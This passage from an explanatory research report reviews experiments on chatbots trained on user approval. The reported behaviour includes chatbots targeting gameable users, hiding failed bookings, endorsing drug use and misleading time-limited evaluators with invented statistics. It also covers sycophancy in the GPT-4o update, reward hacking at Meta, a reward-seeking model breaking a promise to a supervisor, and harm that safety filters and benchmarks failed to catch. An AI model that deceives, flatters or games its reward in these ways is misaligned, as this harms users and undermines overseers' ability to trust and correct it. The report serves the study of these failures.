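In the hardest version, both kinds of user began identically, so the chatbot had to judge them by how they responded to its first reply. It ended up behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

These results show that the chatbot could target gullible users without being told who they were. But half of the users were gameable in all four experiments, which makes targeting much easier. At 50%, any informative clue can push q above one half. If only 2% of users were gameable and the error rates matched those from the hardest version, the average score would be about 0.60, well below the 0.96 from honesty. Williams and colleagues expected the error rates to depend on the share of gameable users. A commercial chatbot that remembers months of conversation might have stronger clues than a single reply provides,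 but these experiments do not show whether those clues would be strong enough.

### Safety data and filters

The team tried to prevent the harm while keeping the benefits of user feedback. They first mixed standard safety data into every round of training, using public datasets of judgements about which answers are helpful or harmless. Even when this data made up 75% of the mix, it reduced harm only slightly, and only in some settings. One likely reason is that general examples of harmless answers don't conflict with a policy that misbehaves only towards a particular kind of user.

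They then used GPT-4o-mini as a filter to remove harmful conversations before the chatbot could learn from them. In different versions, they asked it a simple question about whether the replies were harmful, gave it a long list of principles, or had it rate harm on a five-point scale. They also tried adding the rejected conversations to the thumbs-down examples. Filtering often helped, but no version solved the problem, and none was clearly the best.

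Williams and colleagues found that the filter failed for different reasons in different settings. In the therapy and political conversations, it caught most of the harmful replies, but the chatbot learned to produce them anyway. Suppose the filter removes everything above 2 on the five-point scale. Among the remaining replies, gameable users rate those at 1.9 higher than those at 1.2, so training pushes the chatbot towards more harm. In the next round, more of its replies score above 2. The filter removes these too, but of the replies left, those just below 2 still get the best ratings, so the chatbot keeps becoming more harmful. In the therapy setting, the filter eventually rejected almost every conversation.

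A company that watched its rejection rate would have noticed this. It could also have used the same filter to block replies before they reached users, which would have stopped most of the harm in these two settings.

In the booking and advice settings, the filter often did not recognize what was wrong. It stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking. One user wanted a weekend pass for a film festival but wondered whether the subtitles would be tiring. After the booking system failed, the chatbot agreed that they could be and suggested trying a shorter film or a trailer before buying tickets, without mentioning the error. The filter missed this even though it could see the failed booking and had been instructed to treat hiding errors as deception.

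The new behaviour is arguably worse than the old one, because a user who has decided to stay at home may never learn that the system failed, whereas a user with a false booking finds out on arrival. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about these experiments, Carroll compared the situation to whack-a-mole. As long as users' feedback still rewards manipulation, removing one form leaves room for a subtler one.

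### Benchmarks that missed the change

Williams and colleagues tested their chatbots on three public benchmarks of the kind developers often run before release. The first measures how far a chatbot's answers to quiz questions shift when the user suggests an answer. The second measures whether its feedback on a poem or argument depends on how the user feels about the text. For the third, the chatbot completes each of a set of unfinished sentences 25 times, and the score is the share of sentences with at least one toxic completion. Lower scores are better on all three.

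| Chatbot | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy, with safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Advice | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Politics | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

The chatbot that targeted 2% of its users scored about the same as the original model. The one also trained on safety data scored better than the original on every test, although that data did little to reduce its harmful behaviour in therapy conversations. A developer relying on these scores would have thought the safety data had worked.

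The benchmarks contain no information about the user, so nothing in them triggers the selective behaviour. Security researchers call a hidden response to a trigger a *backdoor*. An attacker normally plants it on purpose, but here it came from ordinary feedback. When a reader suggested running the benchmarks with a gameable user's notes attached, the team expected much worse scores. A company could run a similar test with the notes its chatbot keeps on real users, but outside testers usually don't have access to them.

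### Reasons for bad advice

The researchers also asked a trained therapy chatbot to reason before answering in a private "scratchpad", which it had not used in training. There, it nearly always presented the harmful advice as good for the user. In one test, according to the notes, thousands of doctors were certain the user would die if he took methamphetamine. The chatbot still recommended the drug in nearly all of 20 attempts, in one case reasoning that the doctors were wrong. Less often, it wrote openly about exploiting the user's dependence.

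Williams and colleagues call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning", by analogy with people who find arguments for what they already want to do. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) later trained a Llama model, also of the same size, and saw such reasoning increase during training in all five tasks they tried.

The scratchpads show that asking this chatbot to think first did not bring back its original behaviour. They are not reliable evidence of its motives. The team had instructed the chatbot to keep asking itself why it wanted each of its goals, so that it would give more than vague answers, and this invites elaborate justifications. A model's written reasoning also may not reflect how it arrived at its answer.

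### Gaming or tampering?

Most of what these chatbots learned, including lying about bookings, was feedback gaming. Therapy and political conversations ended after one reply, so the chatbot could not gain from any lasting effect on the user. The pharmacist already wanted to hear that her plan was good, so the chatbot did not need to change what she wanted to win her approval.

The advice setting comes closest to user tampering, because the chatbot gained by changing what an undecided person did. Suppose, with invented ratings, that a user would give a 7 to either a careful first reply or an encouraging one. After the careful reply, she does nothing unusual and gives the second reply another 7. After the encouraging one, she does what she was considering, enjoys it and gives the second reply a 9. The encouraging policy averages 8 instead of 7 only because of its effect on the user. Kasirzadeh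 and Evans's recommender gained in the same way, by making users more partisan and then collecting their clicks.

The simulation still differs from a real case in two important ways. It made the harmful step turn out well, whereas many people who skip their medication or try gambling regret it. The conversation also ended before anyone could find out whether any change in the user lasted.

A longer conversation would allow more lasting influence. Williams and colleagues tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and harm did not increase significantly compared with one or two steps. They concluded that their method was not good enough at learning over long conversations, and they expected manipulation to become more effective as such methods improve. This is plausible, but the experiment does not support it or settle whether training would find a strategy that makes a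 user easier to please over weeks.

### Other models and other audiences

The result might have been a quirk of Llama-3-8B, which was small even in 2024, so the team repeated the experiments with three versions of Google's Gemma 2. The largest had 27 billion parameters, compared with Llama's 8 billion. Harmful behaviour increased significantly in these models too, although the researchers had spent less time tuning the training. An earlier version of the work used a different method, training only on the best conversations, which gave similar results but was slower and less reliable.

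These checks make it unlikely that the result is a quirk, but a model with 27 billion parameters is still far smaller than leading commercial models. A stronger model might be better at spotting gameable users, but its safety training might also be harder to undo. We can't tell from the experiments which would matter more.

Later work with simulated audiences has also used small models. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 people with different personalities, who compared two messages and chose the one they preferred. One training method taught the model to write more like the messages the audience preferred. The other also taught it to predict what each audience member would think of the messages.

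El and Zou measured five kinds of harm for each model and method. Harm rose in 18 of the 20 comparisons, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The largest relative increase was in Qwen's social media posts, where the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. Most other changes were much smaller, and disinformation in Llama's posts fell from 7.8% to 5.5% with the second method. Training for approval often made these models less honest, but the effect was far weaker than in Williams and Carroll's therapy conversations, perhaps partly because El and Zou's simulated audience had no instructions to reward a particular harm.

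They also tested one of the trained models on real people, who preferred its product descriptions to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. The model's training on a simulated audience therefore also worked on a real one. Most of the people who preferred its descriptions were probably responding to better writing rather than to dishonesty, since misrepresentation in them had risen only from 2.3% to 2.6%.

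### Can a language model stand in for a user?

The most serious objection to the original experiments is that the researchers designed the feedback to be flawed. They told the simulated overspender to reward encouragement, and the chatbot learned to encourage overspending. As with Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, the result provides little evidence about how common such an incentive is in practice.

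Williams and colleagues accept that parts of the set-up are unrealistic, including a booking system that never works, but say they wanted to find out whether such behaviour can emerge. They add that the targeting result requires only a small minority of users to give this kind of feedback. Some users probably would, because people like to hear that they are right, often rate an answer before its consequences appear, and can't see everything a chatbot does on their behalf. A few may deliberately reward bad behaviour.

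This is a good reply for the booking setting, where almost anyone would be pleased to hear that their table was ready. It is weaker for the therapy setting, where the argument holds only if gameable users exist, they consistently reward harmful replies, the chatbot can identify them, and enough of them leave feedback. In the simulation, every reply received a rating. If users react to one message in a thousand, as with the hearts on Meta's chatbot, and 2% of users are gameable, a million messages would receive only about 20 reactions from gameable users, though a very large service could still collect thousands.

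The team did not test with real users because repeatedly releasing and retraining a chatbot would have been expensive, and exposing people to one that might endorse their addictions could be unethical. They pointed instead to an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which real evaluators were misled on less sensitive tasks.

Simulated users can also differ from real ones in unintended ways. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark that tests models for 15 manipulation strategies in 1,000 longer conversations, does not train chatbots on approval, but it does use a language model to play the human side. *CogManip* warns that simulated people may not capture the emotional swings, irrationality and resistance of real ones.

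*PRISM-X* (2026) directly compared chatbots' conversations with real and simulated users. The chatbots were more sycophantic than the real users but less sycophantic than the simulated ones, because the simulated users were highly agreeable from their first response and grew more so as the conversation went on. This could make a simulated user too easy to win over. Simulation could also hide a problem, because sycophancy on one side tended to increase it on the other in conversations with real people, but when a simulated user became more sycophantic, the chatbot became less so in its next reply.

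## Training on the reactions of real people, 2024 to 2026

The users in Williams and colleagues' experiments were language models that followed instructions about what to like. Other teams have trained models on the judgements or reactions of real people, or tested trained models on them. Those models usually won more approval, and in several cases flattery or misleading answers seem to have helped. None of the teams checked whether the people had changed in a lasting way.

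### Evaluators with a time limit

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model better at convincing people that its wrong answers are right, even when researchers do not encourage it to deceive. In earlier studies of misleading AI, researchers had told models to deceive people or had chosen rewards that invited cheating.

They used two tasks with known right answers. In one, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a Python program to solve a problem, and the program counted as correct only if it passed all its tests, 34 on average. The models were small, with about 7 billion parameters.

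Wen and colleagues tried two reward models for the questions, one trained on people's judgements of arguments for particular answers and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where members of the public compare answers from two chatbots. They had too few human judgements to train a reward model for the programs, so they watched how people checked code. Their evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The team therefore gave a reward of 1 to any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem, and 0 to the rest.

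After training, 35 experienced readers and 10 university students who knew Python judged the results. They had three minutes for each question and ten for each program, and they earned more for correct judgements. They didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Share of wrong answers approved, before and after RLHF |
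|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' answers were barely more correct than before in any of the three cases. With the first reward model, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

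The original and trained question-answering models both invented evidence, but the trained model's was more convincing. In one case, an evaluator agreed with the trained model because of economic statistics it had made up. The trained model also argued more consistently, whereas the original sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own simple tests, which its wrong programs often passed. In one pair of wrong programs, the trained model's passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program was easier to catch, even though it passed 58.3% of the full set.

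The three-minute time limit probably matters a great deal. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people about 15 minutes to read, so evaluators had to rely on the model's argument. They might have done much better with an hour. But people who rate chatbots rarely spend that long on one answer, and Wen and colleagues suggest that public ratings often take about a minute.

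The programming result is less surprising than the other two, because the researchers designed its reward to imitate hasty human checking. That reward agreed with the evaluators almost as well as they agreed with each other. The Chatbot Arena result is harder to dismiss, since developers commonly use data of this kind. Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding them for actual correctness. Those models gave more correct answers and, when wrong, misled people far less often, so the problem was the reward and not reinforcement learning itself.

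Wen and colleagues found that RLHF made a model's outputs harder to judge. The same people evaluated outputs from the model before and after RLHF, and they made more mistakes on those from the trained version. The paper describes this as RLHF weakening people's ability to evaluate, but the result does not show a lasting effect on the evaluators. In this report's terms, it is feedback gaming without user tampering.

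The team also tried to detect the misleading answers by training a *probe*, a small program that reads a model's internal activity and predicts whether an answer is wrong. A similar probe had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when it saw a trigger. Wen and colleagues' probe did little better than guessing on the model that had learned to mislead through RLHF.

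### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The release was complete by the next day. The new version flattered people, and OpenAI reports that it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced their negative emotions. On Sunday 27 April, engineers changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. The next day they started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

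OpenAI published two accounts within a week. The shorter one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how users' interactions with ChatGPT change over time. According to the longer one, from 2 May, the update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

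OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main reward and 5 on predicted thumbs ratings, while a flattering answer scores 7 and 9. The honest answer wins on the main reward alone, but the flattering one wins 16 to 13 when the two scores are added.

| Weight on main reward | Weight on thumbs | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
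|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 7.7 | 7.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 7.1 | 7.6 |

The main reward is higher for the honest answer in both rows. Giving more weight to thumbs ratings is enough to give the flattering answer the higher total reward, even if nobody's opinion of either answer has changed.

This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI did not establish it. The company calls it an "early assessment" and says only that user feedback "can sometimes" favour agreeable responses and "likely" amplified the shift. Neither account includes an experiment in which OpenAI removed the thumbs reward and kept the rest of the update. Memory may also have contributed. OpenAI had seen it make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. The accounts do establish that the update included the new reward, that the model became noticeably more sycophantic, and that OpenAI's checks did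 not stop the release.

Those checks included standard test sets, on which the model generally did well. None of OpenAI's pre-deployment tests measured sycophancy, although its researchers were already studying related problems. A small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' unease and deployed the model.

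The trial was not an independent check on the thumbs reward because it measured thumbs, along with side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A model that had learned to flatter people into pressing thumbs-up would have looked like an improvement. Williams and colleagues had warned of a similar problem after their chatbot learned to exploit a few users while average satisfaction rose.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user trials look good. It also said it would revise its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". Carroll and colleagues' analysis of horizons suggests that this weighting could discourage flattery that people come to regret, but could also reward the system for changing them in the meantime. OpenAI's accounts do not discuss that risk.

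### Hearts at Meta

Meta's experiment with heart emojis shows more clearly what a reward from users does, because Han and colleagues varied only the weight on that reward in training. They trained three versions of a chatbot based on Llama 3 70B, all with a weight of 0.7 on the reward for helpfulness and 0.3 on the reward for safety. The weight on the predicted chance of a heart was 0 in the baseline version, 0.1 in a moderate one and 0.3 in an aggressive one. The team then randomly assigned users of Meta's chatbot to the three versions.

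| Version | Hearts per 100,000 messages | Change in hearts | Messages containing "bye" | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100 | – | 0.72% | – |
| Moderate | about 110 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| Aggressive | 128 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

The moderate version's increase is barely statistically significant, while the aggressive version's is very unlikely to be due to chance. Even the 28% increase is only 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages.

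The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, even to a user typing gibberish.

We can't tell how many of the extra hearts came from the goodbyes. The reward model had learned to associate farewells with hearts, but users who still want to talk may not give a heart for an unprompted farewell. Wen and colleagues distinguish between exploiting a reward model and misleading a person. The needless goodbyes may have only exploited the reward model, though the cheerful tone probably did please real people.

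Other flaws in the reward are more worrying than the goodbyes. The reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones. It also sometimes penalized the chatbot for properly refusing a request, because people seldom leave hearts on refusals. Han and colleagues tried to fix this by filtering the data, but that helped only marginally, so they relied on the separate safety reward to compensate.

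Han and colleagues had chosen hearts partly because users who gave more of them were more likely to stay. A user whose share of hearts on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. This correlation does not show that winning a heart makes a user return. They suggest training on retention itself in future, although they found that such long-term signals can be much harder to predict. That would be a significant step because the reward would then depend on what users do weeks after a conversation.

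### AI characters and the failure of version 12

In March 2026, Meta described a system whose stated goal is engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) covers 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters that people can create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta released the last eight to the public between August 2024 and April 2025.

A week-long trial compared each version with the one before it. The trials measured *breadth*, roughly how regularly people used the characters at all, and *depth*, the amount of use among those who did. Seven of the eight versions improved on their predecessors, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

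Trained annotators supplied most of the reward by picking the more engaging of two responses. The team also trained models to predict whether real users would continue the conversation within ten minutes, send a heart, press thumbs-up, press thumbs-down, or write a comment.

Version 12 was the exception. Before each release, the team measured how often its reward models scored the new version's responses higher than the old one's. For most successful versions, the figure was between 50% and 65%. For version 12, it was 70.7% on conversations with the public but 43.7% on internal ones. In the live trial, breadth was almost unchanged and depth fell by 2.9%. The characters had also begun to use far more emojis.

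Nie and colleagues conclude that training had pushed the model towards responses for which the reward model's predictions were unreliable. They now treat a very high score as a warning and aim for about 60%, with an upper limit of 65%. The same pattern appeared in the experiment with two reward models that Lambert describes, where gains on one eventually stopped carrying over to the other. In version 12, however, it was real users who did not respond as predicted. This is somewhat reassuring, because training a chatbot too hard against a model of people's reactions can make it less engaging as well as more manipulative.

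Nie and colleagues give four further reasons for not using predicted user reactions directly as a reward in reinforcement learning:

- People often leave a helpful clarifying question unrated and press thumbs-up on the final answer. The reward model then favours long answers over questions.
- People tend to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common. The reward model learns to favour flattering endings, and Nie and colleagues compare this to ChatGPT's problem with sycophancy.
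- Some kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play, have a different balance of positive and negative ratings from others. The reward model can score well by recognizing the kind of conversation, without judging the response.
- The reward model gives too much weight to how happy the user already seemed before the response.

The team settled on a more limited use of the predictions. The system writes several possible responses to a real conversation and scores them, partly on whether the user is predicted to give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation. It keeps the best response as a training example if the score is high enough, and the next version learns to imitate these examples. This is less likely to exploit flaws in the predictions than reinforcement learning is, because it only chooses among a handful of responses that existing models already produce, while reinforcement learning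 keeps pushing the model towards whatever scores higher.

One of their smaller experiments shows that not every bad habit comes from the reward. They removed all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it, so emojis could not affect the score. The average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the model was copying and exaggerating the style of earlier messages in the conversations.

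Companies also use reactions in ways they have not described in this much detail. Nie and colleagues call the methods of Character.AI and Replika, two of the best-known companion services, opaque. It is unclear whether other companion services share Meta's caution about direct rewards.

### Whether the users changed

In Wen and colleagues' experiment, a model misled the people who judged it. The GPT-4o update made the model flatter users, probably in part because of their ratings. Han and colleagues' chatbot became more cheerful and learned a trick that exploited its reward model. Nie and colleagues made characters more engaging, which does not require flattery or deception, but they found that using predicted thumbs-up as the reward would have favored flattering endings. These cases involve feedback gaming, ordinary reward hacking, better service or sometimes a mixture.

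None of these cases shows a lasting change in what users want, and most of the training had a horizon of one response, so it could not have given credit for such a change. OpenAI describes rating individual responses to a prompt, and both Meta teams trained on single responses with the earlier conversation fixed.

In the week-long trials, by contrast, a character that made people more attached to it early in the week could get them to use it more later, and the trial would count that use. By building on the versions that did well, Meta could have selected for such effects, much as the copying step did in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. But the company compared only a few versions, and engineers chose what to change in each one, so selection had far less opportunity to produce such effects than in a population of learners that a computer copies automatically.

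The company also trained new reward models on recent data, so a change in people's tastes could affect the next version's reward. A reward model trained on judgements up to September 2024 agreed with annotators on 72.5% of that month's comparisons, but on only 57.5% of December's. The annotators followed nearly the same guidelines throughout, while the chatbot whose responses they compared kept changing. The simplest explanation for the drop is therefore a change in the chatbot's responses rather than in the annotators' tastes.

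A company that already runs such trials could do a better test with little extra work. After its trial, Meta could have given all three groups the baseline chatbot and counted hearts for another month. If people from the aggressive group had kept giving more hearts than the others, the training would have changed them and not just the messages they received. OpenAI could have run a rougher version of this test when it restored the old model, by checking whether heavy users of the sycophantic version rated candid answers lower than they had before the update. Neither company has reported such a comparison.

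### Repeating what earned reward, or aiming at it

Most of the behaviour so far can be explained simply: training made the models repeat whatever had accompanied high reward. A chatbot that says "bye" to someone typing gibberish does not seem to be working out how to please people. But a model could also learn the more general strategy of working out what its reward depends on and doing that. It might then find ways to win approval that it had never tried in training.

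Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, calls this *reward-seeking* and distinguishes it from reward hacking. In a well-known example of hacking, a boat in a racing game learned to circle and hit the same targets instead of finishing the race. The boat was not reward-seeking, because it had no concept of reward. A model that considers cheating on a programming test but writes honest code because it decides the grader would notice is reward-seeking but not hacking, and it behaves well only as long as it expects someone to check.

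Good behaviour therefore can't tell us whether a model is reward-seeking. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, get round this by changing what a model believes about its grader, the automated process that scores its work. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards one style of code and users prefer the opposite style. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are reversed. If f is one of the two styles, the *grader gap* is

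$$\text{gap}=R(\text{grader likes } f,\ \text{users dislike } f)-R(\text{grader dislikes } f,\ \text{users like } f)$$

where R is how often the model uses f. A model that follows the grader has a large positive gap, and one that follows users has a negative gap.

The documents had to give the two parties opposing preferences because, when they described only one party's preference, models tended to assume that everyone else shared it. The team used documents instead of stating the grader's preference in the prompt because a capable model may recognize such a statement as a test.

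They applied the method to several stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model. The run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. On coding tasks, the model increasingly favored the grader over both users and OpenAI's leadership, which stood in for the developer. Its preference between users and leadership changed comparatively little, so it was not just becoming more responsive to whatever it had read.

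The team then tried a choice that mattered more. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could complete its task only by using it. The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives the share of attempts in which it broke the promise:

| Stage of training | Grader rewards completing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task completed | Gap |
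|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model broke its promise about as often before it read any documents as after it read the ones that favoured completing the task, so those documents did not teach it to lie. The copy that believed honesty earned reward broke its promise 9% of the time, even though its developers supposedly wanted the opposite. That copy would have scored well on an ordinary honesty test.

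To check the method, the team trained three versions of another model, one to please the grader, one to please the user and one to please the leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party each time. It also gave a larger gap for a model that others had trained to cheat on tests, 86 points against 33 for the unmodified model.

These results are good evidence that one training run made a model more sensitive to its beliefs about reward, but they may not hold for other runs. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks, and did not find it. This was one person's project on a training course, so it does not overturn the o3 result, but it suggests that such training does not always have this effect.

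Researchers are starting to ask which features of training matter. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that quantifies the pressures making a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. Researchers can use it to test claims that have mostly rested on verbal argument.

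*Physics of RL* argues from a simple mathematical model that varied training favours reward-seeking. For example, if 1,000 rounds of practice cover 10 tasks equally, a habit that works on only one task has 100 chances to earn reward. If they cover 100 tasks equally, it has 10. Working out what the grader will reward can succeed in all 1,000 rounds in both cases. With enough variety, this strategy can come to dominate even if the model rarely tried it at first.

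What pleases one chatbot user can annoy another. By the same reasoning, training on ratings from millions of people might favour a general strategy of working out what each person wants to hear, but nobody has shown this. Højmark and colleagues studied automated graders and programming tasks, and caution that a model may reason about graders in one setting and not in another. Their experiments also kept the grader separate from the user, whereas chatbot users help grade the model when they press a thumbs-up button.

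Their method could still be adapted to test whether a chatbot aims for its users' approval even when it believes they want something else. One copy of the chatbot would read that people press thumbs-up for agreement but say, when asked, that they want to hear about their mistakes. The other copy would read the reverse. If both copies did what they had read earns a thumbs-up, the chatbot would be aiming for approval.

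## Why a persuasive conversational interface could make it more likely

The argument that language makes this problem worse predates ChatGPT. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) warned that a mistake in training could reward a system that acts only by producing text for manipulating people into giving it better feedback, and that language is a convincing way to do this. The paper calls a message manipulative if the person responds in a way that benefits the system because the message bypassed their reasoning, gave them a faulty belief or feeling, or put them under pressure. The benefit can simply be a higher reward, so the definition doesn't require intent. Examples include flattery, guilt trips and threats to stop talking.

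Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, added the idea of a continuing relationship. One of their examples is Xiaoice, a Chinese companion chatbot whose developers optimized it for the number of turns in a conversation. Its conversations averaged 23 turns, compared with nine in text conversations between people. Burtell and Woodside also pointed out that an AI system never gets tired of a conversation and can draft many replies, then send the most persuasive one.

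A feed has to pick from what others have made, but a chatbot can write whatever works best on a particular user. People trust it because it is fluent and seems to care, and they tell it about their worries and weaknesses, which helps it learn what will influence them. The person it influences then rates it, often within minutes, so training can reward the influence even if the system optimizes only for near-term reward. A chatbot that remembers past conversations can build on that influence later.

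Researchers have tested most of these claims on real people. But in nearly all the experiments, they either told a model to persuade or set its behaviour by hand, rather than training it on its users' approval.

### Writing a message instead of choosing one

A chatbot can respond to a customer's doubts, which an advert or a ranked list can't do. Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024), in *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, give the example of a shopper who asks a chatbot for a leather bag. The chatbot learns that she carries a laptop, suggests a matching sleeve, and offers new reasons when she declines. In their experiment, a shopping assistant based on GPT-4 steered people towards one of two products in a hypothetical purchase. About 36% would have chosen differently if it had steered them the other way. About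 39% did not notice the steering, but it also worked on those who did.

This experiment had no advert or ranked list for comparison, but three larger studies did compare conversation with something else. The largest, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with 19 language models. Some people read a 200-word persuasive message instead. Conversation shifted opinions by 2.9 percentage points more than the message (a 41% increase) when GPT-4o wrote both, and by 3.6 points more (52%) when GPT-4.5 did.

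But the conversations lasted nine minutes on average, while reading 200 words takes about one minute. People who talked to the model may have changed their minds more because they saw more arguments, not because they could reply. Hackenburg and colleagues' other results fit this explanation. Models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, and each additional claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points.

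*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) compared conversations with Gemini 3 Pro to a set of cards that also favoured one side. The 10,101 participants lived in Britain, the United States and India. On public policy, the chatbot changed more opinions than the cards and made more people willing to sign a petition, but it had no significant effect on donations. In an investment task, it changed more people's choices and persuaded more of them to stake bonus money. On health supplements, one version of the chatbot changed more minds than the cards did, while another was worse than the cards at strengthening views people already held.

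The two versions had the same goal, but only one was instructed to use tactics such as appeals to fear and guilt. On public policy, that version used them in 30.3% of its responses, compared with 8.8% for the other, yet it was not significantly more persuasive. Counting manipulative phrases would therefore be a poor way for a company to measure how much its chatbot influences people.

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, came closest to comparing interfaces directly. They asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book and secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. They kept the goal of selling those books constant and varied the means.

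| Interface | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy at identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

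The difference between the search page and the neutral chatbot is not statistically significant. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the model's persuasiveness matters far more than the conversational format. That conclusion seems right but limited, because the search page contained no persuasive writing. The study needed another group, with a search page on which the same model had rewritten every description to favour the sponsored books.

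Such a page might have worked quite well. People were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the model attached caveats to the other books or described them flatly, and neither tactic requires a conversation. Tailoring the pitch to the customer also helped, but less. These are correlations, because the model chose its own tactics, but they suggest that a feed with model-written descriptions could have much of a chatbot's power to persuade.

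### Selecting for persuasion

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested using persuasion itself as the reward. They trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's opinion. At every turn, a language model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. Burtell and Woodside had described this method. As an alternative, the team trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations.

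| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model picks each reply (two Llama models) | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Model imitates persuasive conversations (same models) | No significant change | +4.9 points |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o, March 2025 version compared with August 2024 | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |

With the reward model, a Llama model small enough to run on a laptop became about as persuasive as the August version of GPT-4o. Leading commercial models gained much less, 0.6 points on average, perhaps because their replies were too similar for the choice between them to matter. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that making models larger also helps less than one might expect, adding about 1.6 points for ten times as much computing power in training.

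The loss of accuracy was probably a side effect. When the team told a large Llama model to make up facts, it made more false claims but did not become significantly more persuasive. Persuasive models seem to make more mistakes because they make more claims. Similarly, Wen and colleagues found that rewarding a model for convincing people improved its arguments without making its answers much more accurate.

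These results show that selecting replies for their influence makes a system more persuasive, even when it only chooses among those a model would have written anyway. Reinforcement learning might have a larger effect. But the reward here was a change of opinion, whereas an ordinary chatbot is rewarded for approval, and changing someone's view on housing policy doesn't obviously make them more likely to press thumbs-up.

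### What people tell a chatbot

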